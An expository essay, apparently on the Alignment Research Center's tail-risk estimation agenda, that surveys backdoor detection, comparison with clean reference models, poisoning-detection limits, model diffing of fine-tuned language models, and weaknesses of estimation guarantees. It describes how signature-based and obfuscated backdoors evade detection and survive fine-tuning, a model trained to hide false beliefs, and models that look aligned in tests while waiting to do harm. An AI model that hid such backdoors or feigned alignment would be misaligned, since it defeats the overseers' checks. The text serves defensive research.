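Obfuscation also has the opposite aim from ARC's. It is meant to hide the difference between two circuits, and the obfuscator keeps its random bits secret even in the public-coin version. If obfuscation happened during a training run, the full record would include those bits and the original circuit, so the estimator could analyze the original directly. That circuit might still have failing inputs that nobody can find, but the estimator only needs to estimate how common they are.

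## Comparing the network with a clean reference model

Someone without an authentic training record may still have a clean reference model, M0, to compare the finished network with. In this proposal, the estimator receives M0 and the suspect network M, and estimates how much riskier M is than M0.

Whenever M fails on an input, M0 either fails on it too or handles it safely. Therefore

P(M fails) = P(both fail) + P(M fails and M0 does not) ≤ P(M0 fails) + P(M fails and M0 does not).

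We call the last term the harmful disagreement. If M0's risk is 1 in a billion and the harmful disagreement is 2 in a billion, M's risk is at most 3 in a billion, even if the two models word half their answers differently. If the models pick their words at random, both must use the same random bits. Otherwise, two identical copies that fail at random with probability p on every input would have a harmful disagreement of p(1 − p), and the bound would be almost twice the true risk.

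The inequality doesn't help a developer who estimates the probability of harmful disagreement by sampling. Harmful disagreements are a subset of M's failures, so they are at least as rare and take at least as many runs to observe. But the difference between the models may be easier to analyse than M itself. A developer who doesn't trust the catastrophe detector C to judge M can count every difference in output, harmful or not. This gives a looser bound, which is useful only if the two models nearly always produce identical outputs.

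### Three kinds of reference

The closest reference is an honest repeat of the same run, with the same algorithm, data and seed. If the auditor controls the hardware noise and the weights match exactly, the harmful disagreement is zero. However, the repeat takes as much computation as the original run, and whoever has done it can use M0 instead of M. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar point about defences in general. A defender with clean data can always ignore the suspect model and train a new one, so a defence is worthwhile only if it takes much less work. An exact repeat may still make sense if one trusted auditor does it for many users.

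An honest run with a different seed takes as much computing power and is less informative. The two models will differ on many inputs for harmless reasons, and their rare failures may also occur on different inputs. Suppose each model fails on 1 input in a million, independently of the other. The rate of harmful disagreement is then also about 1 in a million, and the bound is 2 in a million. The bound is correct, but almost all of M's failures count as harmful disagreements, so estimating the rate of harmful disagreement is as hard as the original problem.

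The third kind of reference is the base, the earlier model that a developer fine-tuned (trained further, usually on a much smaller dataset) to make M. The base already exists, and M probably shares much of its behaviour, which leaves less to analyse. A weaker model from a trusted source can serve a similar purpose. People may trust it because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, but the more capable M is, the more often M will differ from it for good reasons.

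### Running both models, and reading both

Suppose M is a copy of M0 to which someone has added a signature-based backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can, by querying both models, find an input on which they differ, so a comparison that only runs the models will find perfect agreement. The models do agree on almost all random inputs. If each message has one valid signature of 512 bits, a random block of 512 bits is valid with probability 2^−512, or about 10^−154. But the owner of the secret key can compute valid signatures, and can therefore construct inputs on which the models disagree.

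Reading both sets of weights can reveal more. If M contains a signature check that M0 lacks, a comparison of the weights may show where the attacker added it. Someone who recognises the check can then estimate the harmful disagreement. This is harder if the attacker also fine-tuned the model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, and those changes could hide the check.

Obfuscation could remove the advantage of reading the weights. Suppose the trainer adds the check from the generator example to M0, so that the network fails when G(x) = y, and then obfuscates the result. If y is random, the check almost certainly never fires, and the new network computes the same function as M0. Indistinguishability obfuscation then makes the new network look like an obfuscated copy of M0 of the same size, even to someone who has the original M0. If the trainer sets y = G(k), no efficient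 test can detect the change, because the outputs of G look random. Having M0 therefore doesn't help an efficient estimator determine whether the harmful disagreement is zero.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors of this general kind exist for any training procedure that ends with obfuscation, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A buyer could refuse obfuscated networks, but an honest developer might also want to obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data.

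### Clean data instead of a clean model

A defender without a clean model may still have clean data and could train reference models on it. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies how far such data can help the defender determine whether someone poisoned M's training data.

In their setup, the N training examples either all come from a clean distribution P0, or each comes with probability γ from the attacker's distribution Pb. Both cases are equally likely, and the detector must say which one occurred. To count as universal, it must keep its error rate below some α for every allowed pair of distributions, so an attacker who knows the detector may choose the worst pair. Pichler and colleagues compare four types of detector, each with at least as much information as the one before:

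- Type 0 receives the trained weights and some clean examples.
- Type 1 receives the training data and some clean examples.
- Type 2 receives the training data and the exact clean distribution P0.
- Type 3 also receives the attacker's distribution Pb.

If examples can take infinitely many values, every detector of the first three types does no better than a coin flip on some pair of distributions. This is true however many clean examples the detector has, and even if P0 and Pb barely overlap.

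Knowing P0 may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that clean examples are drawn uniformly from a huge set, and the attacker draws all the training data from a secret random subset a thousandth of its size. As long as no example appears twice, the poisoned data look exactly like clean data. Repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the subset's size.

The bound for finite sets grows in the same way. For an error rate of 10 percent and distributions that overlap by at most 0.1 percent, universal detection requires at least 10^3,697 training examples for images in the CIFAR-10 format, at least 10^942 for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), and at least 100,000 for a table of heart-disease patients. Detection is possible when examples can take very few values. If there are 100 possible values and the attacker poisons a tenth of the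 data, Pichler and colleagues' positive theorem guarantees the same error rate with about 3.8 million examples.

The negative result also applies to comparisons with reference models. A Type 2 detector can draw any amount of clean data and train any number of clean models with different seeds. The theorem places no condition on the training algorithm, so it could be fine-tuning from a known, clean base. Even then, no universal detector can determine from M whether someone poisoned the fine-tuning data.

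Pichler and colleagues illustrate the attacker's advantage with a toy classifier. The detector checks whether the data look normal along one direction. The attacker, who knows the direction, flips the labels of about half of 150 examples and shifts the examples so that their values along that direction have the same distribution as before. The detector's statistical test does not flag the poisoned data (p = 0.24), even though they move the boundary between the classifier's two answers.

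This is a worst-case result over data distributions, and real photographs are far more structured than arbitrary grids of pixels. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings. They also show that a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as a Type 3 detector whenever a related problem, recognising data from an unfamiliar distribution, is learnable. They conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the data or the attacker. They add that evaluations of almost all published defences use only backdoored models and omit the rate of false alarms on clean ones.

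### Removing a backdoor without a reference

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives methods that can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their guarantee compares the repaired model with an ideal clean model that nobody has to train. The defender can query the suspect model and may also have some correctly labelled examples. The repaired model must behave almost exactly like a draw from a "canonical" distribution, which depends on the true data and not on the suspect model. This must hold for every suspect model that is accurate enough on average, whatever the attacker did to it.

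The strongest version of the guarantee applies to inputs of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of subsets of the values. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true answers are close to a function in which every parity's weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. They also require the suspect model's average squared error to be at most (τ/6)². The attacker then can't shrink a nonzero weight below 2τ/3 or raise a zero weight above τ/3 in absolute value, because either change would push the error over this limit.

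The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a method from cryptography, can find the heavy parities by querying the model. The list it returns is almost certain to be the same whatever the attacker did. The defender then estimates the weights of the listed parities from fresh labelled examples, so the attacker has practically no influence on the repaired model.

Repairing a model in this way can be much faster than learning from scratch. For decision trees of depth at most log n, the repair takes time polynomial in n, whereas the standard method for learning from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps. But the suspect model must already be extremely accurate. With n = 1,000, it can be wrong on at most 1 input in 36 million. Confirming this at 95 percent confidence would take more than 100 million labelled examples with no errors.

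If the true answers are nearly linear, the defender can correct one answer at a time. To find the answer at x*, it picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both and extrapolates from those answers to x*. It repeats this several times and takes the median. It chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, so the model is probably accurate there even if the attacker corrupted everything near x*. Randomised smoothing, a common defence that averages the model's answers around x*, lacks this protection.

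This correction needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, while learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n examples. But extending the line magnifies errors. The suspect model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one. For polynomials of degree d, the error can grow by a factor of around (nd²)^d. Ignoring constants, that is about 700 million when n = 100 and d = 3.

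Both methods assume a known input distribution. If the correct answers have no structure, querying the model on some inputs reveals nothing about the rest, and repair is no easier than training a new model. The guarantee is also of limited use for estimating tail risk, because it allows the clean model to be wrong on a small fraction of inputs, and that fraction may be much larger than the tail risk in question. The guarantee only ensures that the attacker has almost no influence over which inputs those are.

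### Fine-tuned language models and their bases

For language models, researchers instead look for traces of fine-tuning in the model's activations on ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens, then translated these averages into related words. They also added the average differences to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate its new tendencies. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, then wrote about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

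An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the results and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 test models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to the activations did so for 39 percent. In tests on two model families, comparing with an ancestor from before chat training worked about as well as comparing with the immediate predecessor.

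These test models are unusually easy to read because their fine-tuning data all concerned one narrow subject. Minder and colleagues found that broad training of the kind used for chat models left little or no trace. In tests on small models fine-tuned on false facts, the agents averaged no more than 2 out of 5 once an equal amount of unrelated text was mixed into the training data.

A newer method, from *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions in about 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then finds which tokens appear most often across these lists. It worked better than activation differences at every tested ratio of unrelated text to fine-tuning text, up to two to one.

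They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most common tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a belief that reward models favour chocolate in recipes. The choice of text mattered, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

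Other comparisons look for the internal features that fine-tuning changed. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found features that caused the new behaviour in ten test models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and used them to reduce it. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, report that a simpler method, asking a language model to describe how two models' behaviour differs, works about as well as one feature-based method. They also point out that the field has no established criteria for judging these comparisons.

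The methods that compare models on unrelated text work only if fine-tuning has side effects on that text, and a signature-based backdoor need not have any. If M is otherwise identical to M0, the two models give every token the same score on any text that an auditor can efficiently produce, so Kocher and colleagues' method would not detect the backdoor. A method that reads activations might still detect the signature check.

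None of these methods estimates the harmful disagreement. An auditor who has found a third of the hidden beliefs still has no bound on the harm from the others. But the results could help the auditor decide where to look for failures. If the comparison reveals an unexpected focus on chemistry, for example, the auditor could estimate the risk on that subject by importance sampling with many chemistry prompts.

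### Who vouches for the reference

The bound also includes M0's own risk, which is as hard to estimate as the original problem because it is the same problem for a different network. Comparing M0 with its predecessor would still leave the predecessor's risk to estimate. With a complete training record, one could continue back to the random initial weights, where the risk is probably negligible because an untrained language model writes gibberish. M's risk is then at most the initial network's risk plus the sum of the harmful disagreements between consecutive training steps. But if training took 100,000 steps and the total must stay below 1 in a billion, the average harmful disagreement per step must be below 1 in 100 trillion. The sum also counts a failure again each time training removes it and brings it back.

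A failure that both models share never appears as a disagreement. If the base in the generator example already contains a dangerous string y and fine-tuning doesn't change it, the harmful disagreement is zero and all the risk is in M0. A reference trained with another seed can also share failures with M if both runs learned them from the same poisoned documents.

Fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in the base model intact. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change would affect the model's performance on the training examples. Unless those examples include valid signatures, a signature check always outputs "no" on them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that with common types of unit, such as ReLU, small changes to the check's weights don't change this output, so fine-tuning leaves the check in place.

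They also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent has no effect on it. The attacker combines three copies of the network and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so the gradient is zero for every weight. A developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it didn't change, but an attacker could try to protect only the part that contains the backdoor.

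## When a training-relative guarantee says too little

Even with a certified seed, an authentic training record and a trusted reference model, an estimator may satisfy its guarantee by returning the same number for every network. A blind estimator is given the architecture, the training algorithm T and the input distribution D, but not the weights θ, the seed or any advice about them. A guarantee is vacuous if some blind estimator meets it, because it can then be met without any information specific to the network being evaluated.

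For squared error, the test comes down to one comparison. Let p be the tail risk of the network that a random seed produces. The best blind answer is the average of p over seeds, and its mean squared error is the variance of p over seeds. The matching sampling principle of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows as much error as testing with N runs would have. A blind estimator therefore passes whenever

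N ≤ 𝔼_s[p(1 − p)] / Var_s(p).

An estimate can be accurate even when its guarantee is vacuous. If every seed leads to the same risk, the average across seeds is exactly right for every model. Wu and colleagues had to avoid a similar case in their experiments. In a network of tanh units without bias terms, changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output, so the average output over Gaussian inputs is zero whatever the weights. Always answering zero would have been exact, so they added biases, which are constants added to each unit's input. An estimate that ignores the weights is a problem when the risk differs between seeds and someone wants to know about one particular model.

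### Answering zero

An estimator that always returns 0 meets the squared-error bound for any risk up to about 1/N, or 1 in 10,000 with a budget of 10,000 runs.

In this range, sampling is less accurate than always answering zero. If the true risk is 1 in a million, 10,000 runs usually produce no failures, but about one time in a hundred they produce one, giving an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The root-mean-square error of sampling is therefore ten times the error of answering zero, which equals the risk itself.

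The word "mechanistic" in ARC's conjecture doesn't exclude an estimator that returns zero without examining any inputs, because it rules out only generalising from examined inputs. The conjecture also requires accuracy at every budget N, so an estimator can't return zero at every budget for a network that sometimes fails. But for a network with failure probability p, this requirement excludes zero only once N reaches about 1/p, when ordinary testing would start to find failures too.

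### Answering the average

Suppose 1 seed in 1,000 leads to a model that fails on 1 input in 1,000, and the other models never fail. The average risk is 10^−6. An estimator that always returns this number has a mean squared error of about 10^−9, while sampling N inputs has one of about 10^−6/N. The constant therefore passes for every N up to 1,000.

An insurer covering all the models might find the average useful, because it correctly predicts the total number of failures. But a developer about to deploy one of them gets the same figure whether that model is harmless or a thousand times riskier than average.

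The budget at which the constant stops passing barely depends on how rare the bad seeds are. If a small fraction δ of seeds gives a risk of r and the rest give none, the constant passes until the budget N reaches about 1/r. At that budget, testing a bad model has about a 63 percent chance of producing a failure.

Larger budgets rule out the constant estimator, but an estimator can still match the squared error of sampling and be far worse at finding the dangerous models. With N = 10,000 in the same example, it can return zero for almost one bad model in ten if it is exactly right about all the others. Testing each model 10,000 times would miss only about one bad model in 22,000.

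### Advice that contains the answer

An estimator can also ignore θ and copy the answer from its advice π. ARC added the random context c to prevent this, since a short π can't contain the answer for every possible c.

But one answer may suit nearly all contexts. If a model's failures depend only on the part of the input outside c, the risk is the same for every c, and π needs to contain only one number. ARC states its principle for every way of dividing the input, including divisions where the context strongly affects the risk. However, each division counts as a separate architecture with its own estimator and advice, so the guarantee can be vacuous for one division and demanding for another.

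In the practical version of the conjecture, an explaining algorithm E has to find the advice π in about the time that training takes. This may be enough time for a lot of ordinary testing. Training on one example takes about as much computation as running the network three times, so for a network trained on a billion examples, E could run it about three billion times. If the risk is 1 in 100 million, those runs would include around 30 failures, enough to estimate the risk to within about 20 percent. E could put this estimate in π, and the estimator could then copy it. ARC requires the estimator to be mechanistic but does not require this of E. The guarantee would not be vacuous, because the estimate would be a real measurement of this network, but it would have all the limitations of testing.

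### What ARC expects beyond the guarantee

ARC replies that an estimator able to match sampling on every network should do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. It doesn't promise more because a guarantee for every network has to allow for cases where large improvements aren't possible. In ARC's example, a function takes 100 bits, but its output depends on only ten of them, through a table of 1,024 effectively random entries. An estimator with time to check 512 entries can do somewhat better than sampling, but not dramatically so, because the table has no structure to exploit.

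The same example shows when the principle requires an estimator to understand the network. If the table entries are random, always answering one half matches sampling for N up to about 1,000. For larger N, the estimator has to know which ten bits matter, so that it can check 1,024 table entries instead of 2^100 inputs. An estimator that meets the bound at every budget must therefore find this structure. ARC hopes that it would also make good use of structure when the budget is small, but the guarantee doesn't require that.

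The rare-event experiments of Wu and colleagues provide some support. They designed their algorithm to have a low mean squared error on ordinary averages, but it also did best of the five methods they compared for probabilities below 1/N. Two methods that extrapolated from samples came next, followed by always answering zero, and plain sampling came last. At the very smallest probabilities, no method did significantly better than always answering zero.

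These results also pass the vacuity test. Wu and colleagues sorted outputs from 205 random networks by probability into groups that each spanned a factor of ten. If the probabilities in a group were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the best constant answer from a blind estimator given only an output's group would have a relative error of about 54 percent. The algorithm's relative error was below 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, so it was getting useful information from the weights.

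But the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) reply is about structured networks, and these weights were random. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of gradient descent, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC also says that using a compressed description of the weights as advice does not quite work as stated, because a model might begin by applying a one-way function to its weights. The estimator may then need a compressed description of the function's output instead.

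### Stricter guarantees

Measuring relative error is one way to rule out an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton did this with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite when the estimate is zero. If the true risk is 10^−100 and the estimate is 10^−10, the squared error is about 10^−20, but the Itakura–Saito loss is about 206.

The average risk over seeds can still be the best constant estimate when error is measured relatively. This is true for the Itakura–Saito loss because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that someone unsure of the risk minimizes their expected loss by reporting its expected value. Wu and Hilton included the best constant among their baselines.

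In the example with 1 bad seed in 1,000, suppose we count every risk below 1 in a million as 1 in a million, to avoid infinite losses. The best constant estimate is then about 2 in a million, which underestimates the risk of every bad model by a factor of 500. Yet its average loss is only 0.69, the same as for an estimator that is always about four times too high.

Another option is to require accuracy with high probability, such as within a factor of ten for 99 percent of seeds. In the same example, an estimate of zero passes because it is exactly right for 99.9 percent of seeds. This requirement is useful only if the fraction of seeds it exempts is smaller than the fraction that are bad, and nobody knows the bad fraction in advance.

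A guarantee could instead require the estimator to classify correctly 99 percent of the models above some risk threshold and 99 percent of those below it. Requiring both rules out an estimator that gives every model the same answer. For example, one that called every model dangerous would meet only the first condition.

The most direct fix is to require an estimator to beat the best blind estimator, for example by having at most half its mean squared error. Weather forecasters use a similar standard when they compare their forecasts with the long-run average for the time of year.

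Some of these repairs bring back the cryptographic obstacle. In the generator example, if T draws the string y at random, only about one network in 2^n can fail. A guarantee for 99 percent of seeds therefore still allows the estimator to return zero.

No efficient estimator can achieve separate accuracy here. If G maps different secrets to different outputs, the strings y in the networks that can fail have the same distribution as the outputs of G on random secrets. An estimator that recognised most of these networks, and also most of the harmless ones, could therefore tell outputs of G from random strings. The training record doesn't help, because it shows only that T drew y at random. An efficient estimator also can't halve the error of the best blind estimator, because it would have to recognise a substantial share of the networks that can fail.

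The original restriction to T avoided the obstacle because honest runs almost never produce dangerous networks. A guarantee that specifically requires accuracy on dangerous networks no longer avoids the obstacle, however rare those networks are.

The table compares the requirements. Its second and third columns use the example with 1 bad seed in 1,000. The last two use the generator example with a long secret. In one version, T draws y at random and the estimator is given the training record. In the other, a coin flip determines whether T plants a secret, and the estimator is given only the weights. "Impossible" means that no efficient estimator can meet the requirement.

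| Requirement | Always answering zero | Always answering the average | Random y, with record | Coin flip, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of 500 samples | Passes | Passes | A constant passes | A constant passes |
| Finite average Itakura–Saito loss, with no minimum risk | Fails | Fails | Impossible | Impossible |
| Within a factor of ten for 99% of seeds | Passes | Fails | Zero passes | Impossible |
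| 99% accuracy on both high-risk and low-risk models | Fails | Fails | Impossible | Impossible |
| Half the error of the best blind estimator | Fails | Fails | Impossible | Impossible |

If the estimator had the training record in the coin-flip case, it could meet the last three requirements by reading the secret. Ignoring very small risks also limits the difficulty. If only risks above 1 in a million matter, a few million runs are enough to find them, but that is still far more than a budget of 10,000 runs.

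One possible compromise uses ARC's distinction between what training is responsible for and what arose by chance. An estimator would have to recognise dangerous models whose failures training selected or built, but not models that are dangerous by chance. This would rule out a constant answer in the coin-flip case without requiring the impossible when y is random. However, ARC has no formal definition of when training is responsible for a failure.

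### Changing the recipe

A guarantee for one training algorithm may not hold after even a small change to it. When Wu and colleagues tested tanh units, they added biases and changed the distribution of the weights. The experimental results were similar to those for ReLU, but the theorems assume a different weight distribution. For a large language model, T includes the architecture, the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and every later stage of fine-tuning, so changing any of these gives a different T.

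Choosing among K seeds raises the estimator's chance of being wrong by at most a factor of K. The same limit holds for any change to the procedure that makes no set of networks more than K times as likely as before. Doubling the learning rate probably doesn't meet this condition for any useful K, because it can lead to weights that the old recipe almost never produced. The estimator may still work well after such a change, but developers would need new evidence to show that.

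A theorem for every T would cover all these changes, but it would also have to cover algorithms designed to defeat the estimator, such as one that obfuscates the network as its last step. ARC's conjecture allows a different E for each T, so every change of recipe might require a new E. A more practical theorem might cover one family of training algorithms, such as gradient descent on certain architectures. But if the family allowed any training data, an attacker could still choose the data.

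### The people who run the training

Developers also make many choices that don't appear in a training script. They may try several learning rates, go back to an earlier checkpoint when training becomes unstable, remove some data, and pick the checkpoint with the best test results. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano mentions "grad student descent", a nickname for researchers' practice of adjusting their methods until something seems to work better. He warns that a capable model with ambitious long-term goals might look better aligned in tests than other models, so this kind of selection could favour it.

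All these choices belong in T. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models and keeps the one that looks safest. The record of that model's training looks like an ordinary run with a random seed, so E also needs the records of the other 999 runs to account for how unusual the chosen model is. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their version of ARC's conjecture, which assumes access to the training trajectory or the process that selected the weights.

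Human judgement is hard to include in a mathematical definition of T, because nobody can repeat it with a fresh seed. Developers can avoid modelling it by listing all the candidates in advance and adding up the chances of error. For example, 8 combinations of settings, 5 seeds for each and 25 checkpoints per run give 1,000 candidates. If the estimator has at most a 1 in a million chance of being wrong about each, the chance that it is wrong about any of them is at most 1 in 1,000, however the developer chooses among them. If the chance for each is 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives no useful bound. If the developer changes the settings after seeing some results, the list also has to include every candidate that other results would have led to.

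Choosing the model with the lowest estimated risk also favors models whose risk is underestimated. Suppose 100 candidates all have the same true risk, and each estimate independently has a 1 percent chance of being a tenth of the true value. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one candidate is underestimated this way, in which case a developer who picks the lowest estimate will pick an underestimated model. ARC hopes to go further and train the model until its estimated risk is acceptably low. The estimator would then be part of T, so a theorem about ordinary training wouldn't apply. The guarantee would have to cover training that repeatedly changes the model in whatever way lowers the estimate.

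### Inputs from the real world

The inputs can change even if the recipe stays the same. If no input becomes more than R times as common as under D, the tail risk grows by at most a factor of R. Suppose a model's risk is 1 in a billion, and then someone publishes prompts that make it fail. If these prompts become a million times more common, the risk could rise to 1 in 1,000. An estimate of the original risk that is correct to within a factor of ten still gives a useful bound, but one that is correct only to within 1 in 10,000 does not, because a million times that margin is far greater than 1. No finite R covers inputs that never occur under D, such as a new kind of document that did not exist when developers chose D.

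Developers don't have a formula for the prompts that people will send. ARC suggests using a generative model, which turns random bits into realistic inputs. For example, to study how an image classifier responds to pictures of animals, one could connect it to a network that generates such pictures. Together they form one larger network that takes random bits as input, so D has an exact definition. But the generator is a trained network too, and it may model rare inputs poorly. If it produces a dangerous kind of prompt a hundred times too rarely, even a perfect estimator will underestimate the risk from those prompts by a factor of 100. Wu and colleagues call real data, which developers can access only as samples, a key challenge for future work.

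Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that analyzing the model can overcome this problem. In the example of prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, the estimate of 8 in a trillion assumed that the three properties are independent. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

Matolcsi also doubts that an exact definition of D would be enough. Suppose each prompt is ten words chosen at random from a dictionary, and we want to know how often a chatbot will reply with at least 100 words that end in a death threat. The input distribution is simple, but Matolcsi sees no way to estimate the probability of such a reply, because it could come about in so many unlikely ways. If the chatbot can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds.

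ARC usually responds that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model itself knows. This response is most convincing for deliberate harm. A model waiting for an opportunity to do harm must be able to recognise one, and it would have little reason to wait if it didn't expect one to come. An estimator with the same information could use that expectation. Matolcsi isn't sure that ARC's methods would help even here. If the model explicitly considers the probability of an opportunity while planning, that information is present during a single run, and it is unclear how following a whole distribution of inputs through the network would reveal it.

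The response is weaker for accidents. A model probably hasn't learned how often real prompts will make it behave erratically, so an estimate that only matches what the model has learned could be far from the true frequency. Matolcsi therefore doubts that ARC's standard would produce useful predictions of everyday failures.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists separating learning about the data from analysing the model as one of ARC's most ambitious goals. He expects the description of the real world to consist of learned hypotheses, which must themselves remain accurate in new situations. Even an imperfect description could be useful for training, where the estimated failure rate mainly has to fall when the model becomes safer. To use that estimate as a forecast, developers would also need evidence that the hypotheses are right about rare inputs, for which they have the least data.
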